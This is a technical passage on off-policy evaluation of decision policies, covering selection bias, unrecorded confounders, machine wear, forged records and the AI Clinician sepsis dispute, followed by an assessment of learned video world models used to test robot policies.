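Even if the evaluator adds the previous speed to her model and collects data from thousands of shifts, her 95% lower bound can still be wrong far more than 5% of the time. She may have computed bounds for many policies and reported the best one. The operators may have acted on something the records leave out, the machine may have changed since the data was collected, or somebody may have altered the records. These faults don't necessarily loosen the bound, and the usual checks of the model and the weights can miss all of them.

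### The best of twenty bounds

The 95% applies to one policy that the evaluator picked before she saw the records. She may have twenty candidates, perhaps from twenty training runs. If each bound is too high in 5% of data sets and the errors are independent, at least one is too high in $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$ of data sets. She will also act on the highest bound, which is the one most likely to be too high. If all twenty policies are equally good, the highest bound is wrong whenever any of the bounds is, so her error rate is about 64%.

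With normally distributed errors, the highest of twenty such bounds is on average 0.2 standard errors above the true value, and the highest of 500 is 1.4 standard errors above it. Bounds from a single set of records are usually not independent, because the same lucky shifts raise the estimates for similar policies. This dependence makes the error rate lower than it would be for independent bounds.

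Choosing a policy by its estimated value is riskier. Kuzborskij and colleagues warn that this can lead to "dramatic losses", so they rank candidates by lower bound, which penalises policies with noisy estimates. But their theorem covers one policy at a time, so the stated error rate no longer applies to the selected policy's bound.

One remedy is to divide $\delta$ by the number of candidates. For twenty policies, each bound gets an error rate of 0.25%, and the chance that any of them fails is at most 5%, even if the errors are dependent. The bounds become looser, so keeping the same margin takes twice as many records with Hoeffding's inequality and 2.9 times as many with a bound based on the normal distribution. With 2,000 bootstrap repetitions, the evaluator reports the fifth lowest value instead of the hundredth. For 500 candidates, the error rate per bound is 0.01%, which corresponds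 to only 0.2 of a repetition, so 2,000 repetitions are too few.

Division also fails when an algorithm searches a continuous range of policies, because the range contains infinitely many. Madhow and colleagues prove an error bound for tabular models that holds for all deterministic policies at once, so it remains valid when the evaluator chooses one of them after looking at the data. The bound's main term is larger than in their bound for a single fixed policy by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of states, or about 27 for 750 states.

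The other remedy is to choose the policy on one part of the records and compute its bound on the rest, as Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh did in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*. Thomas's group later classed that work as a Seldonian algorithm, its term for one that lets the user define unacceptable behaviour and set the error rate she will tolerate (*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, 2017). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the design to language models. Its algorithm picks a candidate on the first part of the data and tests it on the second. If the test cannot establish safety with enough confidence, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

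Using half the records to choose a candidate policy widens the test's margin by about 41%. Correcting Hoeffding's inequality for twenty candidates widens it by the same amount, but the increase from splitting the records is no larger for a million candidates. The chosen candidate may also be worse, because the algorithm chose it from fewer records. The evaluator can also test only one candidate. If it fails and she tries the runner-up on the same test records, she is choosing among bounds again.

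### Causes that the records leave out

A split protects against luck in the choice of policy, but not against an error that both halves share. Hidden causes produce such errors. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill. The doctors can see who is severely ill, but the records don't contain it. They give a drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones:

| | Treated | Untreated |
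|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 patients, 60% survive | 100 patients, 50% survive |
| Mild | 100 patients, 95% survive | 400 patients, 90% survive |
| All, as recorded | 500 patients, 67% survive | 500 patients, 82% survive |

The drug helps both groups. If every patient received it, 77.5% would survive, and if nobody did, 70% would. Under the doctors' current practice, 74.5% survive. An evaluator who sees only the last row estimates that 82% would survive if nobody were treated, with a 95% lower bound of about 79%. If she stopped treatment on that basis, survival would fall by 4.5 points, to 70%.

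The choice of estimator makes no difference. A model fitted to the records predicts 82% for untreated patients. Reweighting gives each untreated patient a weight of 2, because half of all patients went untreated, and also produces 82%. A doubly robust estimate combines these two methods, which share the same error, so it doesn't correct the result. More records would only make her more certain of 82%.

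Reweighting can work with an incomplete state description as long as both policies act only on information in the records, but here the doctors used information that wasn't recorded. It would still work if each doctor had noted the actual probability of the decision, which software can do but doctors can't. With those probabilities, untreated severe patients would have a weight of 5 and untreated mild ones a weight of 1.25, which gives the correct 70%.

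Statisticians call severity a confounder here, because it affects both the treatment and the outcome. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues argue in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) that observational records nearly always have hidden confounders when the behaviour policy is unknown. Clinicians look at patients and talk to them, and little of what they learn reaches the electronic record. No statistical test of the records can establish that they include every confounder, as Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), so someone who knows the disease has to judge whether they do.

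### Bounds for a stated amount of confounding

Without any assumption about the confounder, the evaluator doesn't know how many of the 500 treated patients would have survived untreated. The survival rate under never treating could be anywhere from 41%, if none would have, to 91%, if all would have. Manski introduced bounds of this kind in 1990, and Namkoong and colleagues consider them too wide to show which of two actions is better.

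A more useful method limits the confounder's influence. In Rosenbaum's model, which Namkoong and colleagues extend, two patients with identical records may differ in their odds of treatment by at most a factor $\Gamma$. In the example, it follows that the treated patients' odds of dying without the drug are at most $\Gamma$ times the odds among the untreated, which are 0.18 to 0.82. The lowest possible survival rate under the never-treat policy is then

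$$0.5 \times 0.82 + 0.5 \times \frac{0.82}{0.82 + 0.18\,\Gamma}.$$

With $\Gamma = 1$ there is no hidden confounding and the result is 82%. It falls to 76% for $\Gamma = 2$ and 71% for $\Gamma = 3$, before any allowance for sampling error. It drops below the 74.5% of current practice when $\Gamma$ is about 2.2. The evaluator can therefore report that never treating is better unless hidden factors change the odds of treatment by more than a factor of 2.2, but she cannot tell from the records whether they do. In this hospital the odds of treatment are 4 to 1 for severe patients and 1 to 4 for mild ones, a factor of 16, so a doctor would have good reason to reject the claim.

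The problem gets much worse with many decisions. If a hidden factor can change the odds by a factor of 1.2 at each of 20 decisions, it can change the relative odds of two treatment sequences by a factor of $1.2^{20}$, or about 38. Namkoong and colleagues conclude that an off-policy estimate is almost always open to question if confounding may affect every decision.

They therefore study the case where confounding affects only one decision. In their sepsis example, unrecorded conditions such as undiagnosed heart failure affect whether a patient gets antibiotics on arrival, but the team then follows standard protocols based on recorded measurements. Even then, a naive bound is so wide that almost any confounding overturns the conclusion. Their method finds a tighter worst case by solving a minimisation problem, and they prove that its estimate converges as the records accumulate. In simulations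 of sepsis care and of interventions for autistic children, the method gave informative bounds over a meaningful range of confounding. The assumption that only one decision is confounded has to come from knowledge of the hospital.

*Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives bounds for processes without a fixed end and tests them on a grid-navigation task. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) covers problems where the behaviour policy's actions depended on part of the state that the evaluator cannot see.

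### A machine that has worn

Exact bounds and bootstrap bounds usually assume that the environment has not changed since the operators made the records. Suppose they recorded 5,000 coin-flip shifts when the machine was new and each fast step that followed another fast step had a 0.05 probability of breaking it. The always-fast policy was then worth 8.40 and the coin-flip policy 8.13. The correct model gives a 95% lower bound of about 8.3 for the always-fast policy, and the evaluator rightly concludes that it was better. By the time she switches to it, wear has raised the probability of a break to 0.1. The always-fast policy is now worth 7.13 and the coin-flip policy 7.79, so switching is a mistake.

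A tabular model still works if the behaviour policy changed during recording, but if the machine changed, the model fits the machine's average behaviour over that period. For example, if the break rate rose steadily from 0.05 to 0.1 while the operators kept records, the pooled rate is about 0.075. The policy's estimated value is then 7.72, but its current value is 7.13.

She could estimate the policy's value separately for each month, fit a trend and extrapolate it to the coming month. Each month has fewer records than the full log, so the forecast needs a wider margin. It also relies on wear continuing as before, and a new gearbox or a different parts supplier would break the trend. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) cites a 2020 method by Chandak and others that extends the Seldonian design to changing environments. That method also searches for a candidate policy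 and then applies a safety test.

### Altered records

Large weights let a few forged records change the estimate a lot. Suppose the evaluator has 1,000 genuine coin-flip shifts and somebody adds four invented ones, each with ten fast steps and no breakdown. Each invented shift has a weight of 1,024 and adds about 10 points to the ordinary importance sampling estimate. About 98% of bootstrap samples contain at least one of the four, so the 95% bootstrap bound is above 10, which is more than any shift can return. The same forgeries have less effect on a correct learned model. It takes about 25 of them to push its bootstrap bound above 7.13, because each adds only nine pairs of fast steps to the 2,000 genuine pairs.

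Exact bounds are safer only when there are few records. A forger needs about $1.2\sqrt{n}$ invented shifts among $n$ records to cancel the margin in Hoeffding's inequality. The share of records this requires falls as the evaluator collects more data, from 4% of 1,000 records to 0.4% of 100,000.

In 2020, Ozisik and Thomas analysed attacks of this kind on Seldonian safety tests and found that a few corrupted trajectories could be enough to make a test accept an unsafe policy. Their defence caps the importance weights, which limits how much any one record can change the estimate, and it requires an upper limit on the number of corrupted trajectories. With a cap of 100, a forged shift adds at most one point to the average over 1,000 shifts. But the cap also lowers the bound when no records are forged, because shifts with a weight of 1,024 supply 4.30 of the always-fast policy's 7.13 points,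 and the cap would leave about a tenth of those 4.30 points.

### The AI Clinician

Most of these problems came up in a dispute about the treatment of sepsis, a severe infection in which organs begin to fail. Intensive-care doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by constricting the blood vessels, but they do not agree on the best doses. In 2018, *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, presented a policy that recommends doses of both.

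Komorowski and colleagues developed it on 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III, a database from a Boston teaching hospital covering 2001 to 2012. They divided each patient's records, up to 72 hours long, into four-hour steps and clustered the measurements into 750 states. Five dose levels for each of the two treatments gave 25 possible actions. The return was +100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died, with slight discounting. They fitted a tabular model by counting transitions, dropped those that occurred fewer than five times, and computed the best policy in the model.

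They repeated this 500 times with different random selections of 80% of the Boston records. Each time they evaluated the new policy on the other 20%, using weighted importance sampling and the bootstrap. They kept the policy with the highest 95% lower bound. After they had built enough models, that bound was above the 95% upper bound for the doctors' policy. They then tested the chosen policy on a second database, with 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units. The median bootstrap estimate was 84.5 for the new policy and 56.9 for the doctors. In both databases, mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the new policy's recommendations. Komorowski and colleagues claimed that the AI Clinician's treatments had, on average, a reliably higher value than the doctors' treatments. They also called for clinical trials before anyone used the system.

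Hospital mortality in the second database was 16.4%. On a scale from −100 to +100, an estimate of 84.5 would require cutting that to about 8% or less. With enough discounting to make the doctors' value of 56.9 match their actual mortality, 84.5 would mean that almost nobody dies.

The lower bound on the Boston data was the highest of 500, and Komorowski and colleagues did not correct for having chosen the highest. They also held one policy fixed and recomputed its value under 500 different clusterings, each of which gives a different estimate of the doctors' policy. The new policy's lower bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound in only 66.4% of cases, which suggests that the choice mattered. They replied to this concern in advance by noting that their selection had discarded the models with low estimates. That does not answer the concern, because discarding low estimates is how choosing the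 maximum produces bounds that are too high.

The second database addresses that problem well because, according to the paper, it played no part in choosing the policy. It doesn't help with hidden confounding, because doctors elsewhere also give more drugs to sicker patients. Komorowski and colleagues did remove one obvious source of confounding by excluding patients who died soon after doctors withdrew treatment.

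The weights are also a problem because the policy picks one action per state, so a single disagreement with the doctor would give a stay a weight of zero. To avoid this, Komorowski and colleagues evaluated a softened policy that follows the recommendation 99% of the time and spreads the remaining 1% over the other 24 actions. One disagreement still makes a stay's weight about 2,400 times smaller than agreement would, if the doctors were equally likely to choose the recommended action and the one they took. Nearly all stays then have positive weights, but most of the weights are too small to affect the estimate much.

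### What the critics showed

Gottesman and colleagues, including Komorowski and two other AI Clinician authors, described several of these weaknesses in May 2018, before the AI Clinician appeared. They built a similar system from the Boston data, also with 750 states and 25 actions. Of 3,855 test patients, on average only 25 had a positive weight under the learned policy. Those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

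They also found that weighted per-decision importance sampling ranked a policy of never giving either treatment above all others. Only patients whose doctors had given neither treatment counted towards that estimate, and they were healthier than the rest. The estimator could have failed because of a hidden confounder or a small sample, and the result doesn't show which. If doctors almost always treat the sickest patients, the few they leave untreated would need enormous weights, and a small test set may contain none of them.

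Comparing actual with recommended doses was no more reliable as a test of the learned policy. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the difference between the two doses. Mortality was lowest where they agreed, giving a U-shaped curve, but a random policy and a no-treatment policy produced similar curves, and for vasopressors the three were indistinguishable. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, and most of the recommended doses were close to zero on the scale of the plot.

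The policy also depended heavily on the choice of states. With 100 clusters, rerunning the clustering from a different random start produced policies that agreed with the first in only 26% of cases. Gottesman and colleagues demonstrated all this on a system related to the AI Clinician. They did not compute the AI Clinician's own effective sample size, and they could only warn about unrecorded confounders.

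Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, criticised the published policy using a figure from the original paper. In most of the 500 models, a zero-drug policy, which withholds both treatments from every patient, scored higher than the doctors' actual care. This is the strongest evidence against the AI Clinician's estimates because it comes from the original system and method.

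Their explanation for it was less secure. Jeter and colleagues suspected that importance sampling ignores patients who died despite good care whenever the new policy would have treated them differently. A policy could then score well by disagreeing with the doctors in hopeless cases. This is possible with weighted importance sampling, which averages only over the stays that match, so a policy that matched only survivors would have a value close to 100. Choosing the best of 500 policies favours any that benefit from this. But showing that the AI Clinician benefited would require examining the patients who had most of the importance weight, and they did not have the original code.

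Jeter and colleagues instead built their own version from 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments, using one-hour time steps. It had a high estimated value, yet for one patient it recommended no treatment during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. This proves that a policy with a high estimated value can make an alarming recommendation, but not that the AI Clinician would have made the same one, since the patients and time steps were different. Jeter and colleagues also suspected that four-hour steps hide rapid deterioration and that a policy rewarded only for survival learns too little about blood pressure, but they did not test either point separately.

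### The reply and later work

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, rejected the rebuilt version as a different model that used only a small part of the data, and called the single patient cherry-picked. Both objections are fair. They also replied that the zero-drug policy's estimate covers only the healthiest patients, so it cannot be compared with the other estimates. They said the AI policy does not have the same advantage, because it gives more vasopressors than the doctors did. This makes it unlikely that the AI policy's estimate is based only on untreated patients, but it doesn't show which patients the estimate is based on.

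They also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the doctors' decisions matched the recommendation. That is reassuring for a single step, but over a stay of 14 independent steps, even a 50% chance of agreement at each step would mean that only about one stay in 16,000 matched throughout.

When Jeter and colleagues asked for evidence that the transition model fitted the data, Komorowski and colleagues used it to simulate the doctors' policy. The model predicted a mortality of 22.47%, and the actual figure was 22.5%. But this agreement is weak evidence that the model can accurately predict a new policy's performance. The working-or-broken model also predicted the old policy's value almost exactly, yet it overestimated the new policy's value by 1.1 points.

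They defended the bootstrap as "safe enough" for healthcare, citing Hanna and colleagues among others. But Hanna and colleagues' recommendations are more restrictive, favouring the model-based bootstrap when the policy is deterministic or the behaviour policy is unknown. The AI Clinician's evaluation used weighted importance sampling with a nearly deterministic policy and an estimated behaviour policy.

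Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged that the dose comparison averaged over each stay, so a patient who received a litre of fluid too much and later a litre too little counted as a perfect match. They also stressed that the system was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses to patients directly. In the same year, several of them co-wrote *guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, which list three questions for readers to ask about a study. One is whether the AI had all the variables that influenced the doctors' decisions.

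Hopes based on such estimates continued after the dispute. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to AI recommendations, still credits models such as the AI Clinician with the potential to reduce mortality from around 13% to around 5%. In the more recent *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), critical care physicians chose treatments for sepsis cases with AI advice, and experts rated the possible dose combinations for each case. These ratings don't depend on importance weights, so comparing recommendations with them can reveal a recommendation that scores well only because of the patients it happened to match. The ratings can't show whether patients would live longer, and the study's other measure, an estimated difference in policy value on held-out patients, is also an off-policy estimate.

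## Learned video models as test environments for robots

Hanna and colleagues expected evaluators in robotics to rely on learned models, but their models predicted only a few numbers, such as a position and a velocity. Many newer robot policies choose actions from camera images and a written instruction, so a model that replaces the robot's surroundings has to predict what the cameras will see. Several groups have trained video generators, called world models, to do this.

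The main attraction of testing robots in a learned video model is that it takes less human work than running real trials. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier project in which 2,500 real trials took 100 hours of human work. Generated video also lets an evaluator test situations that would be dangerous to set up, such as a robot reaching for an object next to a person's hand.

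### Running a policy in generated video

The test starts by giving the policy a real image of the scene and an instruction. The policy returns a short series of actions, such as one second of arm movement, and the world model generates the images that should follow. The policy uses these images to choose its next actions, and the process repeats until the episode ends. A person or a vision-language model (a program that answers questions about images) then watches the video and decides whether the robot completed the task. If success has a reward of 1 and failure a reward of 0, the share of successful videos is the estimate of the policy's value.

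Testing a robot policy in a learned video model is the simulation method described earlier, with images in place of states. It has the same two sources of model bias: missing data and a model that cannot represent the true dynamics.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team describes one such system in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). The team fine-tuned Veo 2, a general text-to-video model, on records of robots doing many different tasks. The model predicts future images from the current image and a planned sequence of robot poses. It generates the views from the robot's four cameras together, because no single camera shows everything.

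The generated physics can be wrong, especially when the gripper touches something. In one Veo video, a new object appears while the gripper handles a different one. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, show an orange that vanishes. They suspect their training videos contain many more frames of moving arms than of objects being handled. Their method later became known as WorldGym.

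Small errors also accumulate, because each generated image becomes the input for the next. Ma and colleagues compared generated with real video over 40 seconds, using a standard measure of pixel accuracy where higher is better. One general video model's score fell from 14.1 in the first eight seconds to 6.9 in the last eight. Another's fell from 14.5 to 13.4. When they gave the second model a memory of the first frame and of earlier stages, its scores for the same two periods rose to 19.8 and 17.4. The Veo episodes lasted only eight seconds, and the team says it has not yet reached its goal of generating consistent video for a minute or more.

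A world model can also produce convincing video that ignores the robot's actions, in which case every policy gets much the same result. Some common measures of video quality give higher scores to video with this fault. Ma and colleagues had people score generated episodes for whether the outcome matched the real one and how faithful the video was. Across the world models they compared, background consistency correlated at −0.45 with these scores, because a frozen video has a perfectly consistent background. The way the actions entered the network also mattered. Drawing the planned gripper movement as an image aligned with the video raised the accuracy of the arm's path from 0.16 to 0.35, while feeding the actions in through attention layers, a common alternative, hardly changed it.

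The judge is a separate source of error. Quevedo and colleagues used GPT-4o, which recognised 95% of the successes in videos from LIBERO, a standard simulator of robot tasks, and 81% in videos of a real robot. It rarely mistook a failure for a success. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) later tested a different judge on 48 real episodes, half of them successes. That judge accepted six of the 24 failures as successes and made no other errors. If it misjudged a quarter of failures in generated videos too, a policy that succeeds 20% of the time would appear to succeed 40% of the time, and one that succeeds 80% of the time would appear to succeed 85% of the time. The two policies would still rank in the right order, but the gap between them would shrink from 60 percentage points to 45. With only 24 failures tested, the judge's true rate of such errors could be anywhere from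 about 12% to 45%.

Ma and colleagues trained a vision-language model to imitate their human scorers, who rated videos on a scale from 0 to 3. On more than 5,000 videos, the model gave the same score as the humans in 87.8% of cases and was within one level in 99.2%. But a one-level disagreement can be serious, because the difference between a 1 and a 2 is whether the video has the right outcome, which is what the evaluator needs to know.

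### Ranking policies

Researchers who report that a world model agrees with reality may mean that it ranks policies correctly, that its success rates are accurate, or that policies fail in it as they do on a real robot. Someone choosing among training checkpoints (saved versions of one policy) needs only the ranking. A lower bound on a policy's value requires accurate success rates, and an engineer repairing a policy needs to know how it fails.

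Most of the favourable evidence concerns how well the models rank policies. The Veo team tested eight checkpoints of one robot policy on a two-armed robot, using five tasks such as putting grapes into a box or a snack bar into a lunch bag. It varied the objects' positions, the background and the wording of the instructions, including typing errors and other languages, which gave 80 combinations of scene and instruction. For each combination, it compared the real result with a Veo episode that started from the same camera images, and people scored the videos. The study used more than 1,600 real trials, including those for the tests on altered scenes described below. The team reports that Veo ranked the eight checkpoints accurately and that predicted and real success rates were strongly linearly correlated.

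The usual measure of a linear relationship is the Pearson correlation. For real success rates $x_i$ and predicted rates $y_i$, with means $\bar x$ and $\bar y$, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)(y_i - \bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2 \, \sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}}.$$

It is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line and near 0 when there is no linear relationship. The Veo team also reports the mean maximum rank violation. Two policies violate the ranking if the world model puts them in the wrong order, and the size of the violation is the difference between their real success rates. The measure takes each policy's largest violation and averages over the $n$ policies:

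$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\,|x_i - x_j|\;\mathbb{1}\big[(y_i < y_j) \ne (x_i < x_j)\big].$$

Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 70% and 30% of real trials, and a world model predicts 50%, 60% and 20%. The model ranks the first two in the wrong order. Their real success rates differ by 0.1, so the mean maximum rank violation is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0)/3, or about 0.07. The Pearson correlation is 0.91. Both figures look good, although every prediction is 10 to 30 percentage points too low.

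### How little a few policies prove

A high correlation from a handful of policies is weak evidence. The standard way to show this is to convert $r$ into $z = \tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$ with Fisher's transformation. For normally distributed data, $z$ has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, where $n$ is the number of policies. With $r = 0.983$ and six policies, $z$ is 2.38 and its standard error is 0.58, which gives a 95% interval for the correlation of about 0.85 to 0.998. With eight policies and a correlation of 0.9, the interval would run from 0.53 to 0.98.

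Some published correlations are based on even less evidence. *WoVR+* (2026) reports $r = 0.97$ from six points, each computed from 120 real and 120 simulated episodes. Treating the six points as independent, the 95% confidence interval is 0.74 to 0.997. But the points come from two policies on three tasks, so the correlation may mostly reflect differences in task difficulty. Suppose two policies succeed in 90% and 80% of trials on an easy task, 60% and 50% on a medium one, and 30% and 20% on a hard one, and the world model swaps the two policies' rates on every task. The worse policy then scores higher in the world model on every task, but the correlation over all six points is still 0.92.

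The correlation also depends on how much the policies differ. If their real success rates are spread evenly from 10% to 90%, a world model whose predictions have random errors of 10 points reaches a correlation of about 0.92. The correlation falls to about 0.28 if the success rates lie between 60% and 70%, which is closer to what an engineer faces when choosing between two good policies. Similar policies are also hard to distinguish in real trials. If each Veo checkpoint ran once in each of the 80 combinations, a difference of less than about 15 points between two checkpoints could easily be due to chance.

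The Veo team ran into this difficulty when it tested altered scenes. It used an image generator to edit the starting picture by changing the background, adding a small or large soft toy as a distraction, or replacing the object the robot had to pick up. The team then rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects and ran five checkpoints in them. Predicted and real success rates were strongly correlated for the backgrounds and the toys. With new objects, all the checkpoints did badly and were harder to tell apart.

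For the best checkpoint, Veo's predictions also ranked the four kinds of change by how much they hurt performance, with a rank violation of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.86. An engineer can use the finding that new objects hurt most and distracting toys least. But that correlation comes from only four points, so its 95% interval runs from about −0.58 to nearly 1.

All these calculations treat the tested policies as a random sample of the policies of interest, but eight checkpoints of one system are not such a sample. A 2026 survey, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, warns that agreement on familiar policies may not carry over to a policy that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the generated video. Picking the policy with the highest simulated score makes it more likely that the chosen policy exploits such a flaw, much as picking the highest of twenty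 lower bounds favours the bounds that are too high.

In a broader test, world models ranked policies much less accurately. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, ran seven world models on 20 tasks from RoboTwin, a simulator of two-armed robots. They computed the correlation over five policies separately for each task and then averaged the results, so differences in difficulty between tasks could not inflate it. When they ran RoboTwin twice, the two sets of success rates had an average correlation of 0.94. The best world model reached 0.60, and the other six lay between −0.31 and 0.26.

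Two differences between the studies may explain the contrast with Veo. The Veo team tested its checkpoints in scenes similar to the ones in its model's training data, and it pooled five tasks for each checkpoint, which averages out errors on single tasks. The evidence supports using a world model to rank related policies in familiar scenes when the differences between the policies are large, but it doesn't show that world models rank policies correctly in general.

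### Predicted success rates

The Veo model underestimated real success rates in both ordinary and altered scenes. Underestimates are less harmful than overestimates for a lower bound, but other studies found overestimates.

Quevedo and colleagues compared their world model with the LIBERO simulator, which served as the truth. They tested OpenVLA, a policy that had produced part of the training data, on four groups of tasks. They then added random noise to its actions and tested the noisy versions on all the tasks together:

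| Policy and tasks | Success in LIBERO | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| OpenVLA, Long | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| With noise 0.1, all tasks | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| With noise 0.2, all tasks | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| With noise 0.5, all tasks | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The world model underestimated the familiar policy's performance and overestimated that of the noisy policies, whose actions were unlike those in its training data. Quevedo and colleagues suggest that the model tends to generate false successes for unfamiliar actions. They tested the judge on real videos, not generated ones, but it rarely labeled failures as successes, so it is a less likely cause of the overestimates.

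They conclude that the world model preserves the ranking of policies, which is true among the noisy versions. But averaging the first four rows gives the unmodified policy a predicted success rate of 0.42, below the 0.50 predicted for the version with the least noise. The true rates are about 0.67 and 0.09, respectively. The predictions have standard errors of up to 0.16, so their order could be due to chance, but they still don't reflect the true gap of almost 60 percentage points.

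This pattern of errors biases off-policy evaluation towards switching to the new policy. The world model underestimates the performance of the old policy, which generated the logged data, and overestimates that of the new policy, which takes less familiar actions. Comparing the two policies inside the world model does not cancel the bias, because the errors are in opposite directions.

Learned video models have also overstated how well policies perform on real robots. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), three policies made more progress on three tasks in both of the world models tested than they did in reality. The real averages are rough, since the study used five real episodes for each task and policy, alongside eleven simulated ones. Ma and colleagues compared their own world model, GigaWorld-1, with three entries from a public competition, on tasks such as putting a banana into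 a basket and folding paper boxes. The competition entries often overstated success, and two of them were particularly overconfident. Ma and colleagues attribute the overstatement to videos that look plausible but do not penalise poor actions. GigaWorld-1 came closer to the real success rates, but they still list optimism about failures that involve contact as a problem for future work.

GigaWorld-1's headline gain of 14.9% over a strong competitor is an improvement in the average of six video measures, not in agreement on success rates. One of the six is how attractive the images look. Another, semantic alignment, had a correlation of only 0.11 with the human scores in the same study.

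Predictions can be too low or too high, depending on the world model and the policy, so an evaluator cannot fix them with a single correction. Running more simulated episodes does not help either, because it reduces only sampling error.

### How policies fail

A world model might predict a policy's success rate correctly and still show it failing for the wrong reasons. Zhang and colleagues tested this by having experts label each failure by type and by the stage of the task where it happened. In a planning failure, the robot goes for the wrong object or does things in the wrong order, and in an execution failure, it drops or misplaces the right object. On RoboTwin, the world models' estimates of how often each type occurred were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average, compared with a difference of 6 points between two runs of RoboTwin itself.

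The world models were even worse at predicting the stage at which policies failed. For the seven world models, the average correlation between predicted failure rates at each stage and those in the RoboTwin simulator, measured over five policies, ranged from −0.12 to 0.10, compared with 0.90 for repeated runs of the simulator. In a task that required arranging blocks by size, one policy failed to grasp the small block in 66% of the simulator's episodes and failed to place a block in 16%. The world model DreamDojo predicted 6% and 46%, so an engineer who relied on it would have worked on placing instead of grasping.

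Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes in a scene that turn success into failure. They moved, turned or resized one object in steps, and ran the policy ten times at each step. They kept pairs of neighbouring steps whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points. For RoboTwin, they selected 60 such pairs and then remeasured the simulator's success rates with new random seeds, which keeps chance in the first measurements from exaggerating the changes. Each of the seven world models then predicted the change for each pair, and 400 of the 420 predictions (95.2%) were too small.

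In one example, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees lowered a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Of seven world models, four predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a decline of only 20 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues call the 95.2% descriptive, because the seven world models share the same 60 pairs and their predictions are not independent. Predicted changes also cannot exceed 100 points, so no prediction can overstate a fall from 100% to 0%. Repeated measurements in RoboTwin differed by only 0.5 to 2 points on average, which suggests that many of the chosen changes were close to that limit. The direction of the change is a fairer test. The best world model for each kind of change predicted the direction correctly in 69% of cases for position, 59% for orientation and 76% for size, counting a prediction of no change as wrong. Repeated runs of the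 simulator agreed on the direction in 95% to 100% of cases.

A world model can understate a change in performance without overstating success. In a LIBERO task, turning a book by 10 degrees lowered a policy's success rate from 100% to 70%, but three world models predicted 0% both before and after. An evaluator relying on these predictions would have rejected the policy in both positions and learned nothing about its sensitivity to the angle.

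The Veo team's safety tests offer some evidence that a world model can reveal real failures. The team generated scenes with a hazard and looked for unsafe behaviour. In one scene, the simulated robot was told to grab a red block quickly and touched a person's hand beside the block. In another, it was told to close a laptop and did so with a pair of scissors lying on the keyboard. When the team rebuilt these scenes with props, the real robot behaved the same way. The study gives examples instead of rates, so it is unclear how many unsafe behaviours the world model missed or how many it predicted wrongly. Such tests may be good enough for finding failures worth checking on a real robot, but an absence of failures in simulation would not justify calling a policy safe.

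### Correcting the simulation with real trials

If a few real trials of the new policy are possible, their results can be used to correct the simulated success rate. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) presents SureSim, a system that does this with prediction-powered inference, which statisticians developed for combining a small set of reliable measurements with many easily obtained predictions.

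The evaluator runs the policy in $n$ real scenes and also simulates each of them, which gives $n$ pairs of a real score $y_i$ and a simulated score $f_i$. She then simulates $N$ further scenes. The simplest form of the estimate is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j' \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i),$$

where $f_j'$ are the scores of the additional simulations. The second term is the average real-minus-simulated gap. If the simulator overstates success by 15 points on average, the gap averages −15 points and cancels the error. The estimate is therefore unbiased however bad the simulator is, provided that all the scenes are random draws from the situations the evaluator cares about.

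A bad simulator makes the estimate noisier instead. Its variance is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(y - f)}{n},$$

and the second term dominates because real trials are few. It is small only if the simulator tends to succeed and fail in the same scenes as the real robot.

Suppose the policy succeeds in 60% of real trials and 75% of simulated ones, and the evaluator has 50 paired trials and 1,000 additional simulations. The simulated average alone has a standard error of 0.014, so its 95% interval runs from about 72% to 78% and excludes the true 60%. The average of the 50 real trials alone has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/50} = 0.069$.

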